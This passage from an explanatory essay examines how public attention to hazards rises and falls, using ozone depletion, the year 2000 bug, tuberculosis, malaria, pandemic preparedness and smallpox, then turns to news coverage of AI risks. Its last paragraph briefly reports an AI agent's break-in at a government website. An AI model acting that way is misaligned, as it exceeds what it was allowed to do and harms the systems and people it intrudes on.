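Their strongest evidence came later. Berg has pointed out that researchers did millions of these experiments in the following decades with no documented harm to public health. When an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the highest rate per trial that is still reasonably consistent with the record (at the usual 95% level) is about 3 ÷ *n*. A million experiments without an accident would suggest a rate below 3 in a million. If people notice only a share *d* of accidents, the limit rises to

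3 ÷ (*n* × *d*)

A new epidemic would be hard to miss, so *d* is close to 1 and the limit stays very low. If people would notice only one in a hundred cases of some slow illness among laboratory staff, the same record is consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 3,300. In 1986 a cluster of cancers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris raised this worry, and later studies did not establish a cause. The calculation also treats all experiments as alike, so a million harmless ones with K-12 are weak evidence about the risk of work on a dangerous virus.

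Since the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA work has taken place on ordinary laboratory benches, and this relaxation of containment became the largest test of the original fear. Containment was a fair explanation for the absence of accidents in 1978, but it is a much weaker one now.

The controversy over accidents with ordinary laboratory strains has ended in a technical resolution, but in 1977 the agreement went somewhat beyond the evidence. Its supporters deserve more credit for guessing correctly than for being certain. Biologists could run the experiment many times and count the results, which nobody can do with nuclear war.

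The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and human gene editing off the agenda, which did nothing to reduce the risk from either. In the 1970s the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, and scientists there later used genetic engineering to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and scientists around the world again called for a moratorium.

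## Technological problems that were repaired: the ozone layer and the year 2000 bug

The test ban and the gene-splicing guidelines each dealt with part of what people had feared. With the ozone layer and the year 2000 bug, governments and companies worked to fix the fault itself, and attention fell once they had done much of the work. Decades of measurements leave little doubt that the ozone repair was real, but nobody measured the year 2000 bug nearly as well, and people still argue about whether it was ever dangerous.

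### Two waves of alarm about ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, are almost inert near the ground. They drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, which then attacks ozone in a cycle:

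Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. A related cycle does far more damage over Antarctica each spring. A ring of winds there, called the polar vortex, traps air cold enough to form clouds, and the clouds help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone (NOAA, 2026).

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Many Americans gave up spray cans, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Interest then faded, but manufacturers kept finding other uses for CFCs, and by 1987 world production of the two main ones was back to about its 1974 level. This first fall in attention was a lapse, because people had dealt only with the part of the problem they encountered at home, as they had with fallout after the test ban.

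The second wave began in 1985, when British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had dropped by more than a third since the 1960s. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. That would only have slowed the build-up of CFCs in the atmosphere, but the treaty also required regular scientific reviews. After the first review, members agreed to end production altogether, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones, with a fund to help poorer countries pay.

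*Sounding the Global Alarm* (Mazur and Lee, 1993) showed that American news coverage of ozone rose in the late 1980s, along with coverage of global warming and rainforests, and was declining by the early 1990s. The decline came too early to be a response to recovery, since chlorine over Antarctica kept rising until about 2000 and the largest ozone hole on record opened in September of that year. In 1995, rich countries were about to stop making CFCs, and the damage was bound to decline as well, but only after a delay, because the gases last for decades. Anyone who looked only at the hole that year would have mistaken the loss of interest for a second lapse, because the damage was still getting worse. With a hazard this slow, the earliest sign of a repair is a fall in what causes the harm.

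### What the measurements show

Countries have phased out 99.5% of the substances that the treaty controls, according to its Ozone Secretariat. The air is recovering more slowly. WMO, the United Nations weather agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak to where they were before the hole appeared.

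The size of the hole in any single year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres, more than twice that of the United States. Chlorine levels hardly changed between the two years. NOAA attributes the growth to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, long the leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger (roughly 10% to 20%) if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. The ozone inside the hole was also less depleted than in the worst years. Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026) reported a lowest reading at the South Pole of 105 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, compared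 with a record low of 92 in 2006.

WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies remained in place. The full 2026 edition was due at the end of that year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and may revise those dates. News reports in November 2026 already put the recovery of the Antarctic hole in the 2070s.

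One reason for a later date is that the treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would shrink. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. Down To Earth gives the new recovery date as about 2073, which is 7 years after 2066, but it quotes 2040 as the original date for most of the world. The length of the delay is therefore safer to rely on than the date.

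### The return of CFC-11

The treaty has also lasted despite cheating. CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam, but since 2010 the treaty has allowed essentially no new production of it for uses that release it into the air. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had been rising since about 2012.

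They could tell because the amount of a gas in the air works like a bank balance:

emissions = natural loss − fall in the amount in the air

The atmosphere then held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11. Natural processes remove about 2% of it a year, according to Associated Press (2018), which comes to about 110,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 60,000. Some emissions were expected, because old foam and refrigerators leak, but these should have dwindled. Montzka and colleagues thought part of the slowdown was due to a change in the winds that carry the gas up to where sunlight destroys it. This change couldn't explain all of the slowdown. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north.

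Researchers estimated the unexpected CFC-11 emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Matt Rigby, one of the researchers, gave a figure of about 10,000 in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, which is within that range. Countries' reports under the Montreal Protocol showed almost no production, so officials who relied on them would have missed the emissions.

Readings in Hawaii suggested that the gas came from eastern Asia. In the summer of 2018 the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. Scientists then used data from monitoring stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When a station recorded a burst of CFC-11, they used weather models to work out where that air had been over the previous days. They traced hundreds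 of bursts to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, enough to account for roughly half of the global increase. The rest may have come from places too far from any station to be detected.

China inspected factories and shut down illegal production. Global emissions fell by about a quarter from 2018 to 2019, back to roughly their 2008–2012 level, and emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level.

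People disagreed about how much harm the episode could have done. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland, called it "rogue production" and told the Associated Press that it would threaten the recovery if it continued. EFCTC, a technical committee of the European fluorocarbon industry, replied that the extra gas added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect recovery even if emissions stayed at that level. The 1% describes the effect at the time, but an extra 13,000 tonnes every year of a gas that lasts about 50 years would eventually build up to 650,000 tonnes (13,000 × 50), more than a tenth of all the CFC-11 then in the air. Salawitch was therefore right that a long violation would threaten the recovery, and the 1% figure is reassuring only because this violation was short.

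It was short because people were still measuring, decades after ozone had stopped being major news. The stations are a constant-effort measure, since technicians keep sampling whether or not anyone is worried. Still, about six years passed between the start of the increase and the publication of the finding, and it was partly luck that two stations were downwind of Shandong. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. At the same meeting they considered a similar discrepancy for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls, because instruments were detecting a different amount than countries report.

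### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. In 1999, a pension program could work out the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 99 to get 64. In 2000, the same program would subtract 35 from 00 and get −35. It might then stop, ignore the minus sign or withhold the payment, depending on its code. Some programs also failed to treat 2000 as a leap year.

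Each repair was simple. A programmer could expand the year to four digits or tell the program to read, for example, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. The second fix was cheaper but only postponed the fault. It was harder to find every date in millions of lines of old code, often without the people who had written it. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion, around 1% of a year's national output. The federal government spent more than $8 billion of that. Worldwide estimates usually start at $300 billion, but they are rough, partly because many companies used the occasion to replace computers they would soon have replaced anyway.

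Some systems failed years before 2000, either in use or in tests. In 1997, a grocer near Detroit sued the supplier of its tills because the tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. The same year, Chrysler tested one of its factories by setting the clocks forward, and the security system stopped anyone from leaving.

The public saw very few failures on 1 January 2000. Alarms or monitoring equipment malfunctioned at a few Japanese nuclear plants without affecting safety. The Pentagon could not use some spy satellite images over the New Year weekend, apparently because of a faulty repair. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its computer recorded a film as a century overdue. Thousands of British card terminals had already failed in the last days of December because they checked dates a few days ahead.

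Staff did not find one of the most serious known failures from the year 2000 bug until May 2000, so a count of what failed on New Year's Day would leave it out. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, which it used to estimate their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. About 150 women received wrong results. Four had babies with the condition after the hospital told them their risk was low, and two others had abortions as a result of the error.

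In February 2000, the Senate committee that had overseen American preparations published its final review, *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. Many commentators had already decided that there had never been a crisis. They had some reason to be annoyed, because the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni had put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%, and others had predicted blackouts and food shortages. A few hundred minor faults seemed trivial compared with those forecasts. Consultants who had sold the warnings had also been paid for the repairs. The repairs were also invisible, since a payroll program that works in January looks the same whether a programmer spent six months on it or never touched it.

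### The countries that did little

The best argument that the year 2000 bug was a false alarm comes from countries that prepared late or spent little. In July 1999 the State Department's inspector general told the Senate committee that about half of 161 countries assessed were at medium to high risk of failures in telecommunications, energy or transport. American officials worried about Italy, Russia and South Korea, among others, but these countries had no widespread blackouts either.

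The economist John Quiggin made this argument in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), and added comparisons within countries. Many small businesses and schools had done little or nothing to prepare, and they also had few problems. He concluded that most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke. In his account, they made repairs in advance because a manager who spent too much on them would face no consequences, while one who spent too little and suffered a failure might be sued or sacked.

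John Koskinen, who had led the American government's preparations, and others who had worked on the repairs offered several replies:

- Poorer countries relied less on computers, and more of their railways and power stations could run by hand, so they had less to repair.
- Banks and telephone companies all over the world bought systems from the same few manufacturers, which sent out corrected versions. A country could therefore receive repairs that it had never paid for.
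- Some governments did a great deal in the last months of 1999, after the published assessments, and late starters could copy methods that others had developed at great expense.
- Countries with little monitoring probably also reported fewer of their failures.

The reply about shared software is the strongest because it undermines the comparison, much as a drug would look useless in a trial if the control group had secretly taken it too. This reply works less well against Quiggin's example of small businesses. They also benefited from corrected software, but that supports his view that they didn't need to hire their own consultants. The reply about reporting is the weakest, since nobody could have hidden a national blackout.

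Neither side can compare repaired and unrepaired versions of the systems that mattered most. Big banks, tax offices and pension funds ran huge programs that their own staff had written, so no manufacturer could send a correction. As far as anyone knows, no large bank left such a system unrepaired. A corner shop that did nothing is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened to a bank that did the same.

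### The preparedness paradox

When preparation prevents a disaster, people may take the lack of a disaster as proof that they never needed to prepare. This preparedness paradox applies to flood walls and vaccines as much as to software, and it can lead people to cut the work that is protecting them. People who wasted money on an imaginary danger can also use the paradox as an excuse, by claiming that their spending is why nothing happened.

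This table uses invented chances to illustrate how much someone could learn about the year 2000 bug from a quiet New Year. Suppose they think the bug was equally likely to be serious or minor. If it was minor, a quiet New Year was almost certain (99%). If it was serious, the chance of a quiet New Year depended on the repairs.

| Where the quiet New Year happened | Chance of it if the bug was serious | Probability that the bug was serious, after a quiet New Year |
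|---|---|---|
| A country that repaired thoroughly | 90% | 48% |
| A country that repaired nothing | 20% | 17% |
| A country with even odds of having received repairs | 55% | 36% |

The last column is the chance in the middle column divided by the sum of that chance and 99%. A quiet day in the United States should hardly have changed anyone's mind about whether the bug was serious. A quiet day in Italy was real evidence against it, but much weaker evidence if Italian banks were running corrected software.

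For the year 2000 bug, the most useful evidence would be records of tests in which engineers ran an unrepaired copy of a system with its clock set forward, along with an estimate of what each failure would have cost. These would be better evidence than the lack of major failures on 1 January 2000. The estimates are needed because a simple count of faults would treat a wrong year at the top of a report the same as a failed payroll. Companies ran thousands of these tests, but few published their results in a form that anyone could add up. They feared lawsuits so much that Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect those that shared what they knew. Comparing similar organisations with the same software, some repaired and some not, would also help. If those that had done less had no more trouble, even in their own custom-written systems, Quiggin would be right about those systems too.

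The early failures and the tests show that the fault could stop a business, and the Sheffield case shows that it could hurt people. Repairing large custom systems was probably worth the money. The available evidence gives much less support to the predictions of general collapse, or to checking every office computer and school timetable.

The ozone layer presents the same paradox, since people sometimes ask what became of the ozone hole as if it had been a fad, but scientists can answer them. They can test the chemistry in a laboratory, and in 1987 research aircraft flying into the hole found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the cycle above) rose. *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) used a model built on that chemistry and estimated that, without the treaty, two-thirds of the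 world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Nobody can observe that world, and the figure depends on assuming that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have kept growing by 3% a year. But scientists can check the same kind of model against the actual atmosphere every spring.

Programmers will have another chance to collect the kind of evidence that is missing for the year 2000 bug. Many systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970, and those that store the count in 32 bits will run out of room on 19 January 2038. If engineers record what breaks in tests before they repair it, people will be able to judge the need for the repairs from those records, and not only from whether the date passes without major failures.

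## Health programmes: disease that returned and disease that was eradicated

Health authorities have often tested by accident what happens without preventive work, which nobody can do for the software repairs made before 1 January 2000. They start a programme against a disease, count the cases, stop the programme and keep counting. If the disease returns, the programme was probably suppressing it.

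### Tuberculosis in New York

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air. Drugs cure it, but patients must take several of them for months. Those who stop early can relapse, infect others and develop drug-resistant strains. TB programmes therefore spend much of their effort finding patients and making sure they finish treatment.

New York City spent about $40 million a year on TB from 1968 to 1973. A fiscal crisis followed, and by 1978 the figure was $23 to $25 million. In 1979 New York State ended a contract that had paid for half of the programme, and a year later direct federal support dropped from $1.4 million to $283,000. The yearly counts come from the New York City Department of Health's *Tuberculosis in New York City, 2000* (2001):

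| Year | TB cases | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2,590 | City programme well funded |
| 1978 | 1,307 | Lowest count, after the fiscal crisis |
| 1979 | 1,530 | State contract ended |
| 1984 | 1,629 | AIDS spreading |
| 1988 | 2,317 | |
| 1990 | 3,520 | |
| 1992 | 3,811 | Peak of the epidemic |
| 1994 | 2,995 | Supervised treatment greatly expanded |
| 2000 | 1,332 | Lowest rate per person recorded until then |

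A change of definition can't explain the low count in 1978, because officials widened the definition that year to include some relapses.

The spending figures come from *The U-shaped Curve of Concern* (Reichman, 1991), an editorial by a New Jersey lung specialist who traced the phrase to his own 1972 paper. Reichman described how a programme's need seems less pressing as its results improve, so governments remove the money and the disease rises again "in proportion to the diminished resources". His graphs plot TB rates, not concern, so readers have to infer the loss of interest from the budgets.

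Funding and cases did not move strictly in proportion. The federal government phased out more than $20 million a year in TB grants between 1970 and 1972, but New York City's cases kept falling for another six years. Some of the city's own cut was reasonable, since it had half as many patients by 1978. Spending per case rose from about $15,000 in 1970 to $18,000 in 1978, a fall of roughly 30% after inflation, which was much less than the fall in total spending. The long delay makes the preparedness paradox more likely, because the officials who cut funding see no harm for years.

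By the late 1980s the programme was failing at its basic task of keeping patients in treatment. Karen Brudney and Jay Dobkin followed 224 consecutive TB patients at a large New York hospital. The hospital discharged 178 of them on treatment and then lost track of 159. Within a year 48 were back with active TB. The hospital discharged 40 of these on treatment again and lost track of 35.

A rival explanation for the epidemic is HIV, which weakens the immune system and makes a dormant TB infection much more likely to become active. CDC, the federal disease-control agency, noted that New York had reported 27% of the country's AIDS cases by the end of 1986, and that TB had risen most in the parts of the city with the most AIDS. Officials publicly linked TB to AIDS early on. In November 1985, seven years before the New York peak, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that TB was making a "dramatic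 comeback", probably linked to AIDS. The city's epidemic therefore grew despite public warnings.

Judging by the yearly counts, HIV played a large role. Cases rose only slightly between 1979 and 1984, when the programme was already short of money, and climbed steeply as AIDS spread. But the recovery is hard to explain if HIV was the whole cause. Frieden and colleagues (1995), in *Tuberculosis in New York City*, found that cases fell by 21% from 1992 to 1994, and by more than 20% among patients known to have HIV. Effective combination drugs for HIV did not arrive until 1996. The change was in the use of directly observed therapy, in which a health worker watches the patient swallow each dose. Enrolment rose from fewer than 100 patients to nearly 1,300.

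Frieden and colleagues also checked whether the fall in cases came from reduced reporting, and found very few unreported cases. Cases dropped in groups where TB usually comes from recent infection, such as homeless people, and rose among elderly and foreign-born people, whose disease more often comes from an infection caught many years earlier. The city would see this pattern if it had interrupted the spread of the disease. Better infection control in hospitals, shelters and jails probably also helped. Most likely, HIV made the problem much worse and the cuts had left New York unable to contain it.

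Published estimates of the cost of the repair range from $750 million to over $1 billion. The higher figure comes from Treatment Action Group (2018), an advocacy group that was then asking the city for more TB money. Comparing these estimates directly with the sums saved in the 1970s exaggerates the difference, because prices roughly tripled between 1973 and 1992.

Treatment Action Group warned that the city was repeating its mistake. It calculated that funding per case had dropped from $54,850 in 2007, adjusted for inflation, to $23,980. Cases then rose from 444 in 2020 to 832 in 2024, before easing to 743 in 2025, according to the New York City Health Department's *New York City Annual Tuberculosis (TB) Summary 2025* (2026). This rise differs from the one in the 1980s, although the graph again forms a U. In 2025, 90% of patients had been born outside the United States, and only 10 had a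 strain resistant to the two main drugs, compared with 441 in 1992. If treatment were breaking down as it did in the 1980s, drug resistance should be climbing. Better detection may also explain part of the rise. The 2020 count probably missed people who avoided clinics during the pandemic, and since late 2022 the city has provided TB screening and related services to more than 30,000 people in shelters and other temporary housing.

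### Malaria programmes that stopped

Malaria has returned often enough for researchers to compare many cases. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, searched the medical literature for places where control efforts had reduced malaria and where it had then risen for more than a single season. They found 75 such resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. At least one published account blamed a weakened control programme, wholly or partly, in 68 of them (91%). The reasons given for the weakening overlapped:

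| Reason the programme weakened | Resurgences (of 68) |
|---|---|
| Shortage of funds | 37 |
| Complacency or poor execution | 32 |
| War or disaster | 17 |
| Deliberate decision to stop | 17 |
| Lack of cooperation from residents | 7 |
| Unknown or unstated | 7 |

Of the 75 resurgences, 44 were also attributed to conditions that helped malaria spread, such as migration and new irrigation, and 24 to resistance to insecticides or drugs.

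The reason malaria comes back is that control usually suppresses it without changing the conditions that sustain it. Epidemiologists describe those conditions with the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, the average number of people whom one infected person would go on to infect if nobody were immune and nobody were doing anything about it. If control blocks a share *c* of transmission, each case leads to

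*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *c*)

new cases. Suppose *R*₀ is 5 and spraying blocks 85% of transmission. *R* is then 0.75 and malaria dwindles. When the spraying stops, *R* heads back towards 5, however few cases are left. A country can stop safely only if something more lasting, such as better housing or drained marshes, has brought *R*₀ itself below 1, or if it can catch every imported case before it spreads.

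The 91% figure is weaker than it looks. Of the 273 causes suggested for the 75 resurgences, only 45 (16%) were supported by any serious analysis. Of those 45, 27 were weakened programmes, so the better evidence points the same way, but there isn't much of it. Complacency is easy to blame once a disease has returned, and because the review covered only resurgences, it would have missed places where programmes grew just as lax but malaria stayed away. Cohen and colleagues also point out that people who work for a national programme may be slow to blame it. Causes are still hard to establish. *Understanding malaria resurgence in the Amhara Region, northwestern Ethiopia*, based on interviews with experts, health workers and residents, names conflict, ecological change and weak health services as causes, but describes its findings as hypothesis-generating.

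The most convincing cases are programmes that ended for reasons unrelated to the local trend in malaria. At Garki in northern Nigeria, a trial of spraying and preventive drugs cut the share of people infected to below 5%. When the trial ended, the share quickly returned to around 50%. In Zanzibar, spraying reduced infection from 76% of people in 1957 to under 5% in 1967. The president, Abeid Karume, then suspended spraying because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof", and by 1973 54% of people on the main island were infected. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes an even better test in Uganda, where malaria came back after a spraying programme stopped and health workers regained control when they resumed it. A coincidental change in the weather could explain either the return of malaria or the renewed control, but is less likely to explain both.

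These cases support Reichman's last step, that disease returns when the work stops. They give less consistent support to his first step, that success causes the cuts. The first step fits Thailand, where foreign aid for malaria control ended in 1970 after the share of blood tests that were positive had dropped to 1.7%. Within six years, the share was 8%. The first step also fits Swaziland, which cut its malaria staff from 36 to seven once people no longer saw the disease as a public health problem. But the United States ended a later project in Zanzibar because it seemed to have failed, and support for Ethiopia's programme stopped after a military coup, which can end funding whether or not a programme has succeeded.

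Resurgence isn't inevitable. Cohen and colleagues cite a list of 50 programmes that eliminated malaria, and found later resurgences in only four of those places. Sri Lanka nearly joined the list. It had 2.8 million cases in 1946 and only 17 in 1963, 11 of them imported. It then stopped spraying, as World Health Organization (WHO) guidance recommended for areas that had apparently interrupted transmission, but its system for finding remaining cases was too weak, and by 1969 it had 538,000 cases.

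### Preparing for the next pandemic

TB officials could watch the yearly count rise, but there is no such count between pandemics, so neglect can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2017 a working group convened by the World Bank described the usual pattern as "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest after it.

The SARS outbreak of 2002–03 killed 774 people and then stopped. Governments strengthened the international rules on reporting outbreaks, but money for SARS vaccines ran out. By 2016 a team in Texas led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi had manufactured a vaccine candidate but could not find anyone to pay for human trials. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is closely related to the SARS virus.

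American spending on preparedness also rose after scares and then fell. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million for emergency preparedness in 2002. By 2019 the grant was $675 million, about half as much after inflation. When Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa in 2014–16, Congress approved $5.4 billion, including roughly $1 billion to help other countries detect outbreaks. As that money ran out in early 2018, officials planned to cut this work from 49 countries to 10, but Congress then provided enough money to avoid the worst of the cuts.

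The neglect was never complete. After Ebola, governments and foundations set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. When COVID-19 appeared, the coalition was already paying for work on a vaccine against MERS, another coronavirus, and could fund COVID-19 vaccines within weeks. Downs expected a burst of attention to leave behind lasting institutions of this sort.

COVID-19 produced the largest burst of attention. In 2022 the World Bank and WHO estimated that preparing properly for pandemics would take about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank opened that September to help poorer countries, began with about $2 billion in pledges, enough to meet that need for about ten weeks. It awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.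 Countries cannot sign it until the members adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for which they had set a target of May 2026. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

By 2026 much of the funding was being cut. The United States had closed its aid agency, which had funded disease surveillance abroad, and left WHO in January 2026. WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than its staff had first proposed. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The most widely used American COVID-19 vaccines used the same technology. The White House pandemic office, which Congress had created after COVID-19, had almost no staff by mid-2025.

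"Neglect" only partly describes these decisions. Some came from officials who had paid close attention to the pandemic and objected to how WHO and the vaccine makers had behaved. Reichman's curve describes governments that forget, and it does little to explain a backlash. A backlash may have a similar effect on preparedness, but a reminder of the danger would do less to reverse it.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of how ready a country is. The Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries' capacities published in October 2019, put the United States first and Britain second. Both later had high death rates from COVID-19. Budget cuts are good evidence that governments are paying less attention, but much weaker evidence of how badly the next outbreak would go.

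### Counting COVID-19 after the tests stopped

In COVID-19, attention directly changed the figures that people used to judge the danger. England stopped offering most people free tests on 1 April 2022. Reported cases collapsed, as the reporting identity predicts when the share detected falls. The Office for National Statistics, however, was still testing a random sample of households every week, whether or not anyone in them felt ill. Comparing two waves, one on each side of the change, separates the disease from the testing:

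| England | Early January 2022 | Mid-July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases reported per day | well over 100,000 | under 30,000 |
| People infected, from the random survey | 1 in 15 | 1 in 17 |
| Hospital patients with COVID-19 | about 17,000 | about 14,000 |

Reported cases were down by more than 70%, while the survey figure was down by about an eighth and the hospital count by about a fifth. Anyone relying on reported cases would have thought the July wave was small. The random survey was a constant-effort measure, and the government stopped it in March 2023.

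The United States' national count of COVID-19 cases ended with the public health emergency in May 2023, but laboratories kept measuring the virus in wastewater, a method that doesn't depend on people getting tested. The following winter, national levels of the virus in wastewater were the highest since the Omicron wave of early 2022. Hospital admissions peaked at about 35,000 a week, compared with about 44,000 the winter before and 150,000 during Omicron.

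Those two measures diverged because wastewater levels track infections, while hospital admissions track severe illness. Wastewater is an imperfect measure, since people shed more virus with some variants than with others. Together, the two suggest that the virus was spreading widely but that each infection was less dangerous, mainly because most people had some immunity by then. People who had lost interest in COVID-19 were therefore partly right about the danger, although the disappearing case counts gave them no good reason to think so.

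### Proving that smallpox had gone

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. When WHO stepped up its campaign in 1967, more than 10 million people a year were still catching the disease. The campaign vaccinated widely and increasingly relied on finding each outbreak and vaccinating everyone around it.

In 1971, before smallpox was eradicated, a WHO expert committee recommended that a country could claim to be free of the disease only after at least two years without a case, and only if its surveillance during those years was good enough to have found one. Sri Lanka's malaria programme failed to meet the second condition.

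Two years is a long time for smallpox to hide. The disease takes roughly two to three weeks to pass from one person to the next, so a hidden chain of infection would need about 35 links to last that long. If searchers had even a 10% chance of noticing each case, the chance of their missing all 35 would be

0.9³⁵ ≈ 2.5%

The calculation assumes that each case has an independent chance of being discovered. In a remote district that no searcher ever visited, the chance of noticing any of the cases would be close to zero, and two years without a reported case would not show that smallpox was gone. The campaign therefore worked hard to check the search itself. In India, health workers visited more than 100 million homes, and assessors went back to a sample of villages to ask whether anyone had come. Searchers carried photographs of the rash and looked for pockmarked children born after the supposed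 last case. WHO offered a reward for reporting a case and raised it to $1,000 in 1978. Laboratories tested samples from suspicious rashes, which turned out to be chickenpox or other diseases.

The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977. International commissions, made up mostly of experts from outside the country concerned, inspected the records and visited the places where they thought cases were most likely to have been missed. They sometimes asked for more searching before they certified a country. A global commission reviewed this work and concluded in December 1979 that smallpox was gone. WHO's members declared it eradicated on 8 May 1980.

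Smallpox eradication was unusually easy to prove because nearly everyone who caught the disease developed a visible rash, it left scars, and no animal carried it. Malaria parasites can live for months in people who feel well, and mosquitoes spread them unseen, so a malaria programme with the same budget and determination would have had much more trouble proving that the disease was gone.

The strongest evidence that smallpox had been eradicated came after the declaration. Countries stopped vaccinating the public around 1980, so each new generation grew up without protection, yet nobody has caught smallpox naturally in more than four decades. Malaria had returned to Sri Lanka after health workers withdrew the measures controlling it, but smallpox did not return because the virus was no longer circulating.

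The declaration covered only natural infection. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had probably escaped from a laboratory in the building where she worked. The Soviet Union later produced the virus as a weapon. The United States and Russia still hold official stocks, and in 2014 workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, at least two of which contained live virus. If the virus escaped today, it could spread more easily than in 1978 because few people under 50 have been vaccinated. Several governments keep vaccine stockpiles in case this happens.

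## News coverage and opinion polls on AI risks

The longest records about AI are newspaper coverage and opinion polls. They can show whether coverage and concern moved together, and whether either has faded as Grady and Castro predicted in 2023. They can't show whether AI has become more dangerous, and nobody looks for harm done by AI the way health workers went from house to house looking for smallpox.

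### Coverage before ChatGPT

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz searched the New York Times from 1986 to 2016 and paid people to rate the paragraphs that mentioned AI. Coverage fell after the late 1980s, when commercial AI systems disappointed the companies that had bought them. This loss of interest was reasonable, because AI that hardly worked couldn't do much harm. Coverage rose sharply from 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout the period, although fear of losing control of AI had become much more common by 2016.

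*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), by Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues, found similar optimism in five large American newspapers between 2009 and 2018. Articles discussed benefits more often than risks, but were more specific about the risks. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) found much the same balance in a larger sample from the chatbot era, in which 17,590 of 91,930 English-language articles about AI, or about 19%, mentioned a negative impact. Coverage of AI can therefore grow a lot without adding much about its risks.

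### What the OECD counts

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the largest attempt to count press reports of harm from AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. The service groups articles about the same event, so fifty articles about one scam count once. Software then labels the event an incident if an AI system contributed to harm, or a hazard if it plausibly could.

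By mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries, but not all of them recorded harms. Four of the ten entries dated 10 November were hazards, including Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed American ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years. The same day's incidents included Australia's decision to create an AI regulator, because the decision followed an OpenAI agent's break-in at a government website in June. A government's response to an old harm can therefore raise the count without any new harm, and if the break-in already had its own entry, the monitor counted one event twice.

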